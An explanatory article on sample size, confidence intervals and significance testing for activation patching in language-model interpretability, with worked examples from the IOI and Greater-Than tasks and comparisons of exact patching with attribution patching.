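# Sample size, uncertainty and significance testing in activation patching

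## What a patching experiment measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the activations of one part, which are the numbers it computes. The researcher then runs the network on a slightly different input, replaces that part's activations with the saved ones, and looks at how the output changes. A large change means that the part carries information about how the two inputs differ. The technique is widely used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

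The size of the change varies from one pair of inputs to the next, so researchers average over many pairs. That average depends on which pairs they used, and it may differ from the average over all the pairs they could have used. Estimating how large the difference might be is an ordinary statistical problem, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) notes that results seldom come with an estimate of uncertainty.

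### One experiment, step by step

The usual worked example is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary", and the plausible wrong one is the subject, "John". For every possible next word, the model computes a logit, a raw score that is then converted into a probability. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model favours the right name. Across 100,000 generated sentences of this kind, the average logit difference was 3.56, and it was positive in 99.3% of them.

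Patching needs a partner for each sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second mention of the subject to the other name, which here gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer flips to "John", while the length and the grammar stay the same. The original sentence is the clean prompt and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. The experiment then takes three runs:

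1. Clean run: the model reads the clean prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. Corrupted run: the model reads the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records the logit difference, still computed as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Patched run: the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −2.1 in the patched run. The patch has raised the logit difference by 1.4. Zhang and Nanda divide this increase by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is 7 here. The result is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely.

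Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising. In noising, the reverse, the model runs on the clean prompt and the researcher inserts an activation from the corrupted run to see how much this weakens the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric. If either of two components can do a job alone, noising one has no effect because the other still does the job, while denoising either one restores the answer.

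The components can be large or small. An attention head is a unit inside a layer that moves information between words of the prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A position is the place of one token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. An edge connects one component's output to another component's input. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of the components and edges that researchers consider responsible for one task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 heads.

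To find such components, researchers repeat the patched run for every candidate. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* patches the residual stream (the running total of component outputs that later layers read) at every layer and position, then plots the resulting logit differences as a heatmap, a common figure in interpretability papers. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, so a map of layers against positions in GPT-2 small has 168 cells. Averaging each cell over 500 prompt pairs, the number Zhang and Nanda used for their map of heads, would take 84,000 patched runs, which helps explain why researchers limit the number of prompts.

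A cell's value depends on the corrupted prompt as much as on the component. Wang and colleagues corrupted their sentences with three unrelated random names, so that no name appears twice, whereas Zhang and Nanda's swap keeps a repeated name and changes only which one repeats. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked all 144 heads by their noising effect under both kinds of corruption. Head 5 of layer 5 (L5H5, counting from zero) ranked second with the random names but outside the top 26 with the swap. That head helps detect that a name has occurred before, which is still true after the swap.

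### From one prompt pair to a population

Méloux and colleagues write the effect of a component e on a single prompt pair as

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here x is the clean prompt and x_corr the corrupted one. M_e(x) is component e's activation on x, and Y(x, m) is the output score, such as the logit difference, on x when e's activation is set to m. The right-hand term is the score on the clean run, and the left-hand term is the score on the same run with e's activation replaced by its corrupted value. This is called noising, and a component that helps with the task gets a negative S because patching it lowers the score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so helpful components get a positive S.

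Nobody cares much about one pair. The quantity of interest is the population mean effect, the expected value of S when pairs come from some distribution D:

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)], with (x, x_corr) drawn from D

Since researchers cannot run every pair in D, they run n of them and take the sample mean as an estimate:

estimate of μ_e = (1/n) × the sum of S(e, x_i, x_corr,i) over the n pairs

Statisticians call the quantity they are trying to estimate the estimand, a term that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies to interpretability. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes that researchers write out the estimand in full, including the distributions of inputs and interventions, before they report a number. For example, the formula in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages over the prompts within each dataset and then across datasets,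 so a dataset of 50 prompts counts as much as one of 5,000. Pooling all the prompts would also give a legitimate average, but it would describe a different population and have a different value.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

With the weights and both prompts fixed, the network is a deterministic function, so running the same patch twice gives the same number, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. There is no instrument noise to average away, as there would be in a laboratory measurement. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with the study of brains, weather and economies, since researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a neural network with "perfect precision and accuracy".

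The remaining uncertainty comes from which prompts were sampled. A different 500 pairs would have given a somewhat different average, and rerunning the original 500 doesn't show how different. The statistical appendix of *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the unique matched pair of inputs as its unit of sampling. It does not count repeated runs of one sequence as new samples, and it gives no interval for prompt sampling when a condition has only one unique pair.

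Some interventions add randomness of their own. For example, a researcher can corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words, and each draw of noise gives a slightly different effect. More draws reduce that part of the error but are no substitute for more prompts. In the same appendix, the researchers average 12 repetitions of each random intervention and report the spread across repetitions separately from the uncertainty over prompts.

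### Which average the claim is about

The uncertainty in a result depends on the claim it is used to support. A sample mean can describe the prompts tested, estimate the mean over a family of templates, or serve as evidence about the task as people understand it.

A claim about only the prompts tested has no sampling error. For example, "on these 500 pairs, patching this head lowers the logit difference by 0.29 on average" is a computed fact, so a confidence interval around it would be meaningless. Readers rarely want to know the average for those particular prompts, though.

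Sampling statistics work best when the target is a template family. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, sentence frames that a program fills with random names, places and objects. The program defines a precise distribution and can draw from it without limit, so the population mean exists, and a researcher can estimate it as closely as the available computing allows. Sampling statistics are harder to apply to hand-picked collections. To study factual recall, Zhang and Nanda selected 145 prompt pairs from an existing dataset, and anyone who puts a confidence interval on the average over those pairs has to say which wider population they represent.

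The task as people understand it covers more sentences than any template family. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the drink. A human reader would see the same task and the same answer, but GPT-2 small's average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about the subject instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model preferred the wrong name in 0.4% of cases, so the added length did not cause the drop. These figures describe the whole model's behaviour and are not patching effects. But Wang and colleagues also saw that some heads of the circuit attend to the repeated indirect object. This pattern never arises in the original templates, so sampling more sentences from those 15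 templates would not have revealed it.

A narrow confidence interval computed from template prompts estimates the mean effect precisely only for prompts from that template. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching does not support claims about behaviour outside the prompt distribution the researcher chose. Testing whether a result carries over requires new kinds of prompts.

### Standard deviation, standard error and p-value

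In an invented example, a researcher noises one head on ten prompt pairs, and the logit difference falls by 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.0, 0.4 and 0.4 (the negative value means it rose). The sample mean is 0.40.

The standard deviation, here 0.32, measures how far a typical pair lies from the mean. The standard error measures how far the mean of ten such pairs typically lies from the population mean. For independent pairs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, here 0.32/√10, or about 0.10. With 100 pairs, the standard deviation would stay near 0.32, because individual pairs would vary as much as before, but the standard error would fall to about 0.03. The bootstrap, which redraws pairs from the sample, is another way to estimate the standard error.

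A null hypothesis is the precise claim that a test is designed to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the head's population mean effect is zero. For a whole circuit, it might be that the circuit performs as well as the full model. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of drawing a sample at least as far from it as the observed one. The mean of 0.40 is four standard errors from zero, and a t-test, which assumes that the effects roughly follow a bell curve, gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the head had no effect on average, about three in every thousand samples of size ten would be at least this extreme. The p-value is commonly misread as a 0.3% chance that the head has no effect.

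Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising head L9H9 lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.294 across 1,000 IOI pairs, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that would cover the population mean in 95% of repeated samples) of ±0.037. This implies a standard error of only about 0.02, but a standard deviation across pairs of about 0.6, twice the mean. The head's effect on any one sentence is therefore hard to predict, even though its average effect is estimated precisely.

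With that many prompts, a trivial effect can also pass any significance threshold. Noising head L9H0 raised the logit difference by 0.024, with an interval of ±0.008. This implies a p-value below one in a million, but the shift is less than 1% of the model's usual logit difference. Such results are likely to be common when prompts are easy to generate, so researchers should look at the size of an effect before its p-value.

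### Interactions that more prompts do not remove

The estimand itself is also a problem. Noising measures what causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics from which patching borrows its theory, calls the natural indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that this is the sum of the component's pure indirect effect, which denoising measures, and an interaction term for how much that effect depends on the rest of the network. For L9H9, the pure effect is +2.575 and the interaction is −2.281, so the noising effect is only +0.294. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 0.294 but would not separate the two terms. Switching to denoising doesn't solve the problem, since L5H5 has a noising effect of +1.082 but a denoising effect of only +0.020. The interaction tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, and a researcher can measure it for each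 pair with four runs, one unpatched run of each prompt and one patched run in each direction.

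## How many prompts a patching experiment needs

The number of prompt pairs an experiment needs depends mostly on how much the effect varies from pair to pair. One measure of this variation is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the effects divided by the absolute value of their mean. The ten invented effects in the previous section had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so their CV is 0.8.

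### How much effects vary in practice

Méloux and colleagues measured the CV of each edge's effect across prompt pairs for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. They first computed the exact effects by patching each edge alone on each pair. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean, a CV of about 0.5. They also estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients instead of a separate patched run for every edge. With EAP, the CV was often above 1.

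It isn't entirely clear which task these figures describe. Méloux and colleagues write in their results that the computation required restricted them to IOI, but their caption for the main plot names Greater-Than, in which the model reads a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. Most likely they ran both tasks and the main plot shows Greater-Than, since they put a similar plot for IOI in an appendix and list both tasks when they discuss limitations. The two tasks also use different scores, a logit difference for IOI and a probability difference for Greater-Than. A CV of 0.5 is therefore a rough guide from one small model.

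Attention heads can vary much more. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' figures imply a CV of about 2 for head L9H9 and above 5 for L9H0, the head with a trivial but significant effect. The CV grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so weak components always look unstable by this measure. L9H9's mean is probably small relative to its spread because its pure effect and interaction nearly cancel.

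### Prompts for an interval of a given width

Suppose a component's effects have population mean μ and standard deviation σ. With n independent pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × σ/√n, to either side of the sample mean. Dividing that distance by the size of the mean gives the relative half-width r:

r = 1.96 × σ / (√n × |μ|) = 1.96 × CV / √n

Solving for n gives the sample size:

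n = (1.96 × CV / r)²

An interval of plus or minus 10% around an effect with a CV of 0.5 requires (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 96.04 pairs, which rounds up to 97. With a CV of 1, it requires 385 pairs. Doubling the CV or halving the interval's width quadruples the number of pairs required.

| CV | Pairs for ±20% | Pairs for ±10% | Pairs for ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 97 | 385 |
| 1 | 97 | 385 | 1,537 |
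| 2 | 385 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

A relative target suits strong components but makes little sense for weak ones. Estimating the trivial effect of L9H0 to within 10%, for example, would take about 11,000 pairs. For weak components it is better to fix an absolute half-width h for the 95% confidence interval, in units of the score, and use n = (1.96 × σ / h)² pairs. If a researcher wants to estimate every head's effect to within 0.05 logits and the most variable head has a standard deviation of 0.6, 554 pairs are enough for all of them.

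Either way, the researcher needs to estimate the spread before choosing n, usually from a pilot run. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from 50 pairs is typically within about 10% of the true value. The estimate of the CV is much less accurate because it divides by the estimated mean. With a true CV of 2, the mean of 50 pairs has a standard error equal to 28% of the true mean. This is another reason to plan in absolute units.

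These formulas also assume that the sample mean follows a bell curve, which fails when a few prompts carry the whole effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, saw a few components that had a real effect on only one clean prompt, for example because they responded to one particular name. A small sample will often miss the effect of a component that matters on 5% of prompts, with no sign that it did. A sample needs 59 random prompt pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one on which the component acts.

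### Prompts for detecting an effect or ranking two heads

Detecting that an effect differs from zero takes far fewer prompts than measuring it well. A test at the usual 5% threshold rejects the null hypothesis of no average effect when the sample mean lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The sample mean itself scatters around the population mean with that same standard error. For 80% of samples to land beyond the threshold, the population mean has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The requirement is therefore

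|μ| = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n

and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × CV² ≈ 7.8 × CV²

The 80% is the power of the test, the probability that it detects an effect of this size. By this formula, a CV of 1 requires 8 pairs and a CV of 2 requires 32. A t-test requires slightly more, about 10 and 34, because it accounts for the standard deviation being an estimate. Testing many components at once requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the multiplier. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a Bonferroni correction raises it from 7.8 to about 19.5.

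An experiment with just enough prompts to detect an effect still gives an imprecise estimate of its size. The mean lies 2.80 standard errors from zero, so the 95% interval extends 70% of the mean in each direction. Thirty pairs might be enough to show that a head matters but too few to measure its effect precisely.

Ranking two heads is harder, since what matters is the difference between their effects, and that can be much smaller than either one. Suppose heads A and B have average effects of 0.50 and 0.45, each with a standard deviation of 0.30. Either effect is easy to tell from zero, but the difference is only 0.05. For each prompt pair, the researcher subtracts B's effect from A's. The variance of this paired difference is

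σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × c × σ_A × σ_B

where c is the correlation between the two heads' effects across prompts. If prompts that make A matter more also make B matter more, most of the variation cancels in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.13, and a test needs about 57 pairs to detect it with 80% power. With no correlation, the standard deviation is 0.42 and the test needs about 565.

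You can only tell which case applies from the per-prompt differences, so it is worth saving each head's effect on each prompt as well as the averages. Comparing the heads' separate confidence intervals is not a substitute for examining these differences. With 57 pairs, each head's interval in the example extends 0.08 to either side, so the intervals overlap heavily even though the paired test would usually find the difference.

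### Prompts that share a template

The formulas so far assume independent pairs. When prompts are generated from templates, two prompts from the same template tend to have similar effects, so the second adds less information than one from a new template would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household.

To work out the loss, write each effect as the population mean, plus a deviation shared by the whole template, plus a deviation specific to the prompt. Let ρ be the share of the total variance σ² that comes from the template deviation, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. With k templates and m prompts from each, there are n = k × m prompts, and the variance of their mean is

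ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(k × m) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

An experiment with 20 prompts from each of 15 templates, the number of templates that Wang and colleagues used for IOI, has 300 prompts. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 300 prompts are worth about 45 independent ones. A researcher who ignored the templates would report a standard error 2.6 times too small, and the 95% interval would cover the population mean only about 55% of the time.

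Adding prompts from the same templates hardly helps. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent prompts approaches k/ρ, which is 50 in this example. Using ten times as many prompts, 3,000 from the same 15 templates, gives the equivalent of about 49 independent prompts. No number of prompts from these templates can provide the equivalent of the 97 independent pairs needed for a 10% interval at a CV of 0.5. With 40 templates, 7 prompts from each would be enough, 280 in total.

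Using several prompts per template can save time, because someone has to write each template and check that the model performs the task on it. Without that work, one prompt from each of many templates would be best. If a new template takes as much time as patching q prompts, the best number of prompts per template is √(q(1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ at 0.3 and a template that takes as much time as 20 prompts, this gives about 7. If an experiment already has far more prompts per template than the formula gives, adding templates is a better use of time than adding prompts.

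A pilot run is enough for a first estimate of ρ. Suppose effects within a template have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the 15 template averages, each over 20 prompts, have a standard deviation of 0.35. The variance of the averages is 0.1225, of which 0.25/20 = 0.0125 comes from variation between prompts within a template. The remaining 0.11 comes from differences between templates, so ρ is 0.11/(0.11 + 0.25), or about 0.3. Each component has its own ρ. With few templates the estimate is rough, so it is safer to assume a higher value.

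The design effect matters when a claim extends beyond these 15 templates, as most claims about a task do. If the claim covers only these 15, differences between them add no uncertainty, and 300 prompts spread evenly across them give a slightly more precise estimate than 300 independent draws.

Prompts can share names as well as templates. Kramár and colleagues built a reduced version of IOI from six names, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 prompt pairs. Those pairs are the whole population for a claim about the six names, but only a sample of six for a claim about names in general.

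### The cost of exact patching

The number of forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) that exact patching needs grows with the number of components times the number of prompt pairs. For edges, Méloux and colleagues put it at 2 × edges × prompts. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small takes 6.3 million passes at 97 pairs and 25 million at 385. Half of those passes recompute the clean run, and saving it once per prompt avoids them. Patching the model's 144 heads takes only about 14,000 patched runs at 97 pairs.

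Exact patching of heads remains practical in fairly large models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that 1,600 exact head measurements took 14 seconds on Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. At that rate, patching every head on 385 short prompts would take a little over an hour.

In the same study, exact patching of all 14,336 individual neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. At the slower rate, covering 385 prompts would take more than 13 hours for one layer, and the model has 42 layers. Longer prompts add to the work because each neuron counts separately at each position. Kramár and colleagues calculated that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

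### Why more prompts don't fix attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids the multiplication by estimating every component's effect at once. The researcher runs the clean and corrupted prompts, then makes one backward pass to compute the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each activation changes. A component's estimated effect is its gradient multiplied by the difference between its corrupted and clean activations. This takes three passes per pair whatever the number of components, so 385 pairs need 1,155 passes.

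The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from one activation to the other. This assumption fails badly in attention, where a softmax turns raw scores into weights between 0 and 1. When only one raw score changes, the softmax is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the raw score is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at the clean end is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02, about 45 times too small. Kramár and colleagues identified this as one of the two main reasons why attribution patching fails to detect important components.

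An error of this kind can recur on every prompt, and averaging doesn't remove it. If the attribution estimates have standard deviation σ across prompts, and their long-run average differs from the true mean effect by a bias b, then the expected squared error of an average over n independent prompts is

b² + σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With σ = 0.6 and a bias of −0.1, the two terms are equal at 36 prompts. At 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval has narrowed to ±0.037, but its center is still 0.1 too low on average, so it almost never contains the true mean.

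Kramár and colleagues also found cases where a component's direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel, so that a small relative error in one of them removes most of the estimated total effect. These cases, however, tended to depend on the particular prompt pair, and their correction for cancellation helped less on a distribution of prompts than on single pairs. Averaging over prompts therefore removes some of the error but not all of it.

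The high CVs that Méloux and colleagues measured for EAP also mix the two. They attribute the high values to noise from the approximation, but they also report that EAP scores generally have a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. If both fell and their ratio rose, the mean must have fallen proportionally more than the standard deviation. At least part of the higher CV would then reflect a bias towards zero, which more prompts cannot correct.

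A common variant of the method introduces another bias. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute value of the estimate over prompts so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel. This makes it less likely that a component goes unnoticed, but it measures a different quantity from the mean effect. For a head like L9H0, with a mean of 0.024 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the average absolute effect would be about 0.10 if the effects were normally distributed. More prompts would bring the estimate closer to 0.10, about four times the mean, rather than to the mean itself.

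### Errors measured in 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the absolute errors of the attribution patching estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of the exact effects. The resulting error was consistently largest on factual completion, where the model finishes a statement of fact.

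| Task | Models | Error on the top five components |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15% to 22% |
| Greater-Than | 4 | 7% to 44% |
| Factual completion | 5 | 42% to 69% |

The 7% error comes from Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than and deserves some caution. Zhang and Wang reported no results for several other methods on that combination because the task needs each two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits them. Excluding that result, the smallest error is 15%.

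The error of attribution patching also depends on the kind of component. Across all heads, important or not, the median relative error was 4% to 7% in the four models tabulated. It was 33% to 35% for neurons patched before their activation function, and 42% to 45% for the residual stream. Researchers need attribution patching least for the residual stream, because exact patching there takes relatively few runs. The Mary and John heatmap, for example, would take only about 16,000 runs on 97 pairs.

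Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher notices. In GPT-2 small on IOI, L4H11 ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They correct for this with a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient changes as the patch is applied. Computing it takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. The correction moved L4H11 up to 12th. It helped much less on factual completion, where it reduced the error for Gemma-2-2B from 52% to 43%.

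These errors are averages of per-prompt errors, so they don't show how much error would remain if the effects were averaged first. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this more directly on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split 50 groups of calibration prompts in half and computed each head's error in both halves. The errors in the two halves had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.81, so if attribution patching was inaccurate for a head on some prompts, it tended to be inaccurate for that head on others. They then averaged the effects over 100 further groups. The remaining errors mostly had the same sign across heads, with a net sum of 81% to 96% of the sum of their absolute values. Random scatter would have left roughly equal amounts of positive and negative error.

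### A bound on missed components

A researcher who uses attribution patching to choose candidates can check those candidates with exact patches, which exposes any overestimates. Underestimated components never reach the check. Kramár and colleagues proposed a way to limit how large a missed effect could be, as part of AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching from 2024. The procedure is as follows:

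1. Rank all components with AtP\* and set aside the top K, for example 1,024, for exact patching.
2. Draw a random prompt pair and a random subset of components, patch the whole subset at once and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
3. For each remaining component, compare the average effect of the subsets that included it with the average of those that did not. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect.
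4. Test the null hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least some threshold θ, then find the smallest θ that the test rejects for every remaining component.

The null hypothesis is that a component has a large effect, rather than no effect, because the researcher wants to rule out large effects. The resulting θ is an upper confidence bound on the effect of any component that the ranking missed. The test needs no correction for the number of components, because the bound can be claimed only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for all of them.

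Each random subset comes with its own prompt pair, so the same runs cover both components and prompts. When Kramár and colleagues applied the procedure to a distribution of prompts, it used substantially less compute than exact patching of all 1,024 candidates on every pair. Where no large effect had been missed, the bound kept tightening as they added samples.

The main weakness is the assumption that effects add up. Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased without interactions, and that under a simple model of interactions the bias grows with the proportion of components in each subset. The heads of the IOI circuit interact strongly, as the decomposition of L9H9 in the previous section illustrates, so a bound for that task could be too optimistic. They also assume that subset effects are roughly normally distributed, and suggest a bootstrap as an alternative that is more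 reliable but needs more computation.

### Correcting the average with a few exact measurements

Since part of the error recurs from prompt to prompt, a researcher can measure it on a few prompts and subtract it from the rest. This is the idea behind GUIDED-AP, the method that Zhang, Zheng and Wang introduce. To estimate average effects over many prompts, it works like this:

1. Run attribution patching on a set of calibration prompts, and measure some of the components exactly on those prompts.
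2. For each component measured, compute the error on each prompt (the exact effect minus the estimate) and average these errors.
3. Run attribution patching alone on all the prompts of interest, average the estimates, and add each component's average error from step 2.

The correction reduces b, while the fast estimates from many prompts keep σ²/n small. It works best when the errors vary less between prompts than the effects do, because a few exact measurements are then enough to estimate the average error well.

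Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on the attention heads of the same two Qwen models. For each of six combinations of model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts and evaluated the corrected averages on 100 other groups. The table shows how the correction changed the error relative to plain attribution patching.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
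|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | 75% lower | 79% lower |
| Subject-verb agreement | 19% lower | 25% lower |
| IOI | 5% higher | 52% higher |

On factual completion, the measurements covered only 13% of the heads in one model and 18% in the other, and the remaining heads kept their uncorrected averages. When Zhang and colleagues used the same 1,600 measurements directly as estimates of the average effects, the error was 6 to 15 times larger than with the correction. The gains on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the noun) were too uncertain to establish.

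The failure on IOI probably comes from the choice of calibration measurements. On each prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured the heads with the largest attribution estimates, so a head's exact measurements came from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Its error on those prompts may differ from its average error. They also prove that a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. A correction calculated from a biased selection of prompts can violate either condition.

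Calibration takes time at the start, which is worthwhile only if the study then analyses enough prompts. The study could instead use the same computing time to run exact patches on the heads with the largest estimates for each prompt. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues projected that it would become the better choice after 527 to 2,744 prompts. Exact patches were better in all twelve comparisons with 100 prompts and in ten of the twelve with 1,000. These are projections from measured running times and from errors on the 100 evaluation groups, and they made this comparison after seeing the main results.

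Most of the sample sizes calculated above for a 10% interval fall below that break-even range. Exact patching is the better choice for a study of a few hundred prompts that covers only heads, if there is enough compute. GUIDED-AP becomes attractive for longer analyses, or when a high CV raises the required number of prompts into the thousands. In either case, choosing the calibration measurements at random would avoid the selection problem that probably spoiled the IOI results, although it would use many of the exact measurements on heads that attribution patching already estimates well.

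## Confidence intervals over prompts

Researchers usually compute a confidence interval for an average patching effect with either the bootstrap or a formula based on the t distribution. Neither method requires running the network again if they have saved the effect for each prompt pair.

### A t interval by hand

Suppose noising one head on ten prompt pairs lowers the logit difference by 0.9, 1.1, 0.2, 1.6, 0.7, 1.3, 0.1, 2.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The calculation goes like this:

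1. The effects add up to 10.0, so the mean is 1.0.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4.02. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of pairs, gives 0.447, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.67.
3. The standard error is 0.67/√10, or 0.21.
4. For ten pairs, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96.
5. The 95% interval is 1.0 ± 2.26 × 0.21, which runs from 0.52 to 1.48.

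If the pairs are independent draws and their effects are normally distributed, 95% of intervals computed this way, each from ten new pairs, would contain the population mean. The proportion is approximately 95% if the pairs are independent and their effects are close to normally distributed.

The interval estimates the mean effect, not the range of effects on individual prompts. Four of the ten effects lie outside it, and a 95% range for the effect on one new pair would be much wider, from about −0.6 to 2.6. The mean of a second experiment with ten pairs would fall inside the first interval only about 85% of the time, not 95%, because the second mean has sampling error too.

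### The bootstrap

The t interval depends on a formula for the standard error of a mean. Many quantities in patching studies, such as a ratio of two averages or a head's rank among 144 heads, have no such simple formula. The bootstrap handles them by using the sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw n prompt pairs at random from the n in the sample, with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
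2. Recompute the mean effect, or whatever the study reports, on the drawn pairs.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, for example 10,000, and keep every result.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. For a 95% interval, read off their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The endpoints of a bootstrap confidence interval depend slightly on the random draws. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use. He calculates that a percentile endpoint meant to cut off 2.5% of the bootstrap distribution needs about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of cutting off between 2.25% and 2.75%. More resamples reduce only this variation and add no information about unsampled prompts.

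With infinitely many resamples, the bootstrap standard error of a mean has the same formula as the ordinary one, except that the sum of squares is divided by n instead of n − 1. In the example it is √(4.02/10)/√10, or 0.20, compared with 0.21 from the ordinary formula. The bootstrap value is too small by a factor of √(9/10), about 5%, because effects lie closer to the mean of their own sample than to the mean of the population.

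### Percentile, BCa and studentized intervals

Reading off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles gives the percentile interval. Two other bootstrap intervals try to correct its faults.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same resampled means but takes its endpoints from different percentiles, which it adjusts using two numbers. The first comes from the share of resampled means that fall below the original mean, which is one half when the distribution is symmetric. The second measures how skewed the effects are, using the means computed with one pair left out at a time. In the example, the single large effect of 2.4 skews the data to the right, and the BCa endpoints are roughly the 3.9th and 98.5th percentiles.

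The studentized interval, also called bootstrap-t, resamples a ratio. For each resample, the researcher computes

t\* = (resample mean − original mean) / (standard error within the resample)

The interval runs from the original mean minus the 97.5th percentile of t\* times the standard error to the original mean minus the 2.5th percentile times the standard error. About 35% of resamples leave out the pair with the effect of 2.4. Those resamples have a low mean and a small standard error, so t\* is strongly negative. In the example, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are about −3 and 1.75, so the interval extends much further above the mean than below it. This asymmetry is appropriate because a sample that happens to miss the large effects underestimates both the mean and its uncertainty.

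| Method | 95% interval for the ten effects | Width |
|---|---|---|
| t interval | 0.52 to 1.48 | 0.96 |
| Percentile bootstrap | about 0.63 to 1.41 | 0.78 |
| BCa bootstrap | about 0.66 to 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Studentized bootstrap | about 0.65 to 1.6 | 0.95 |

The percentile interval is the narrowest because its width reflects the small bootstrap standard error and it doesn't adjust for uncertainty in the standard deviation, as the t distribution does with its larger multiplier. When effects are normally distributed, a nominal 95% percentile interval covers the population mean about 85% of the time with 5 pairs, 90% with 10 and 94% with 50.

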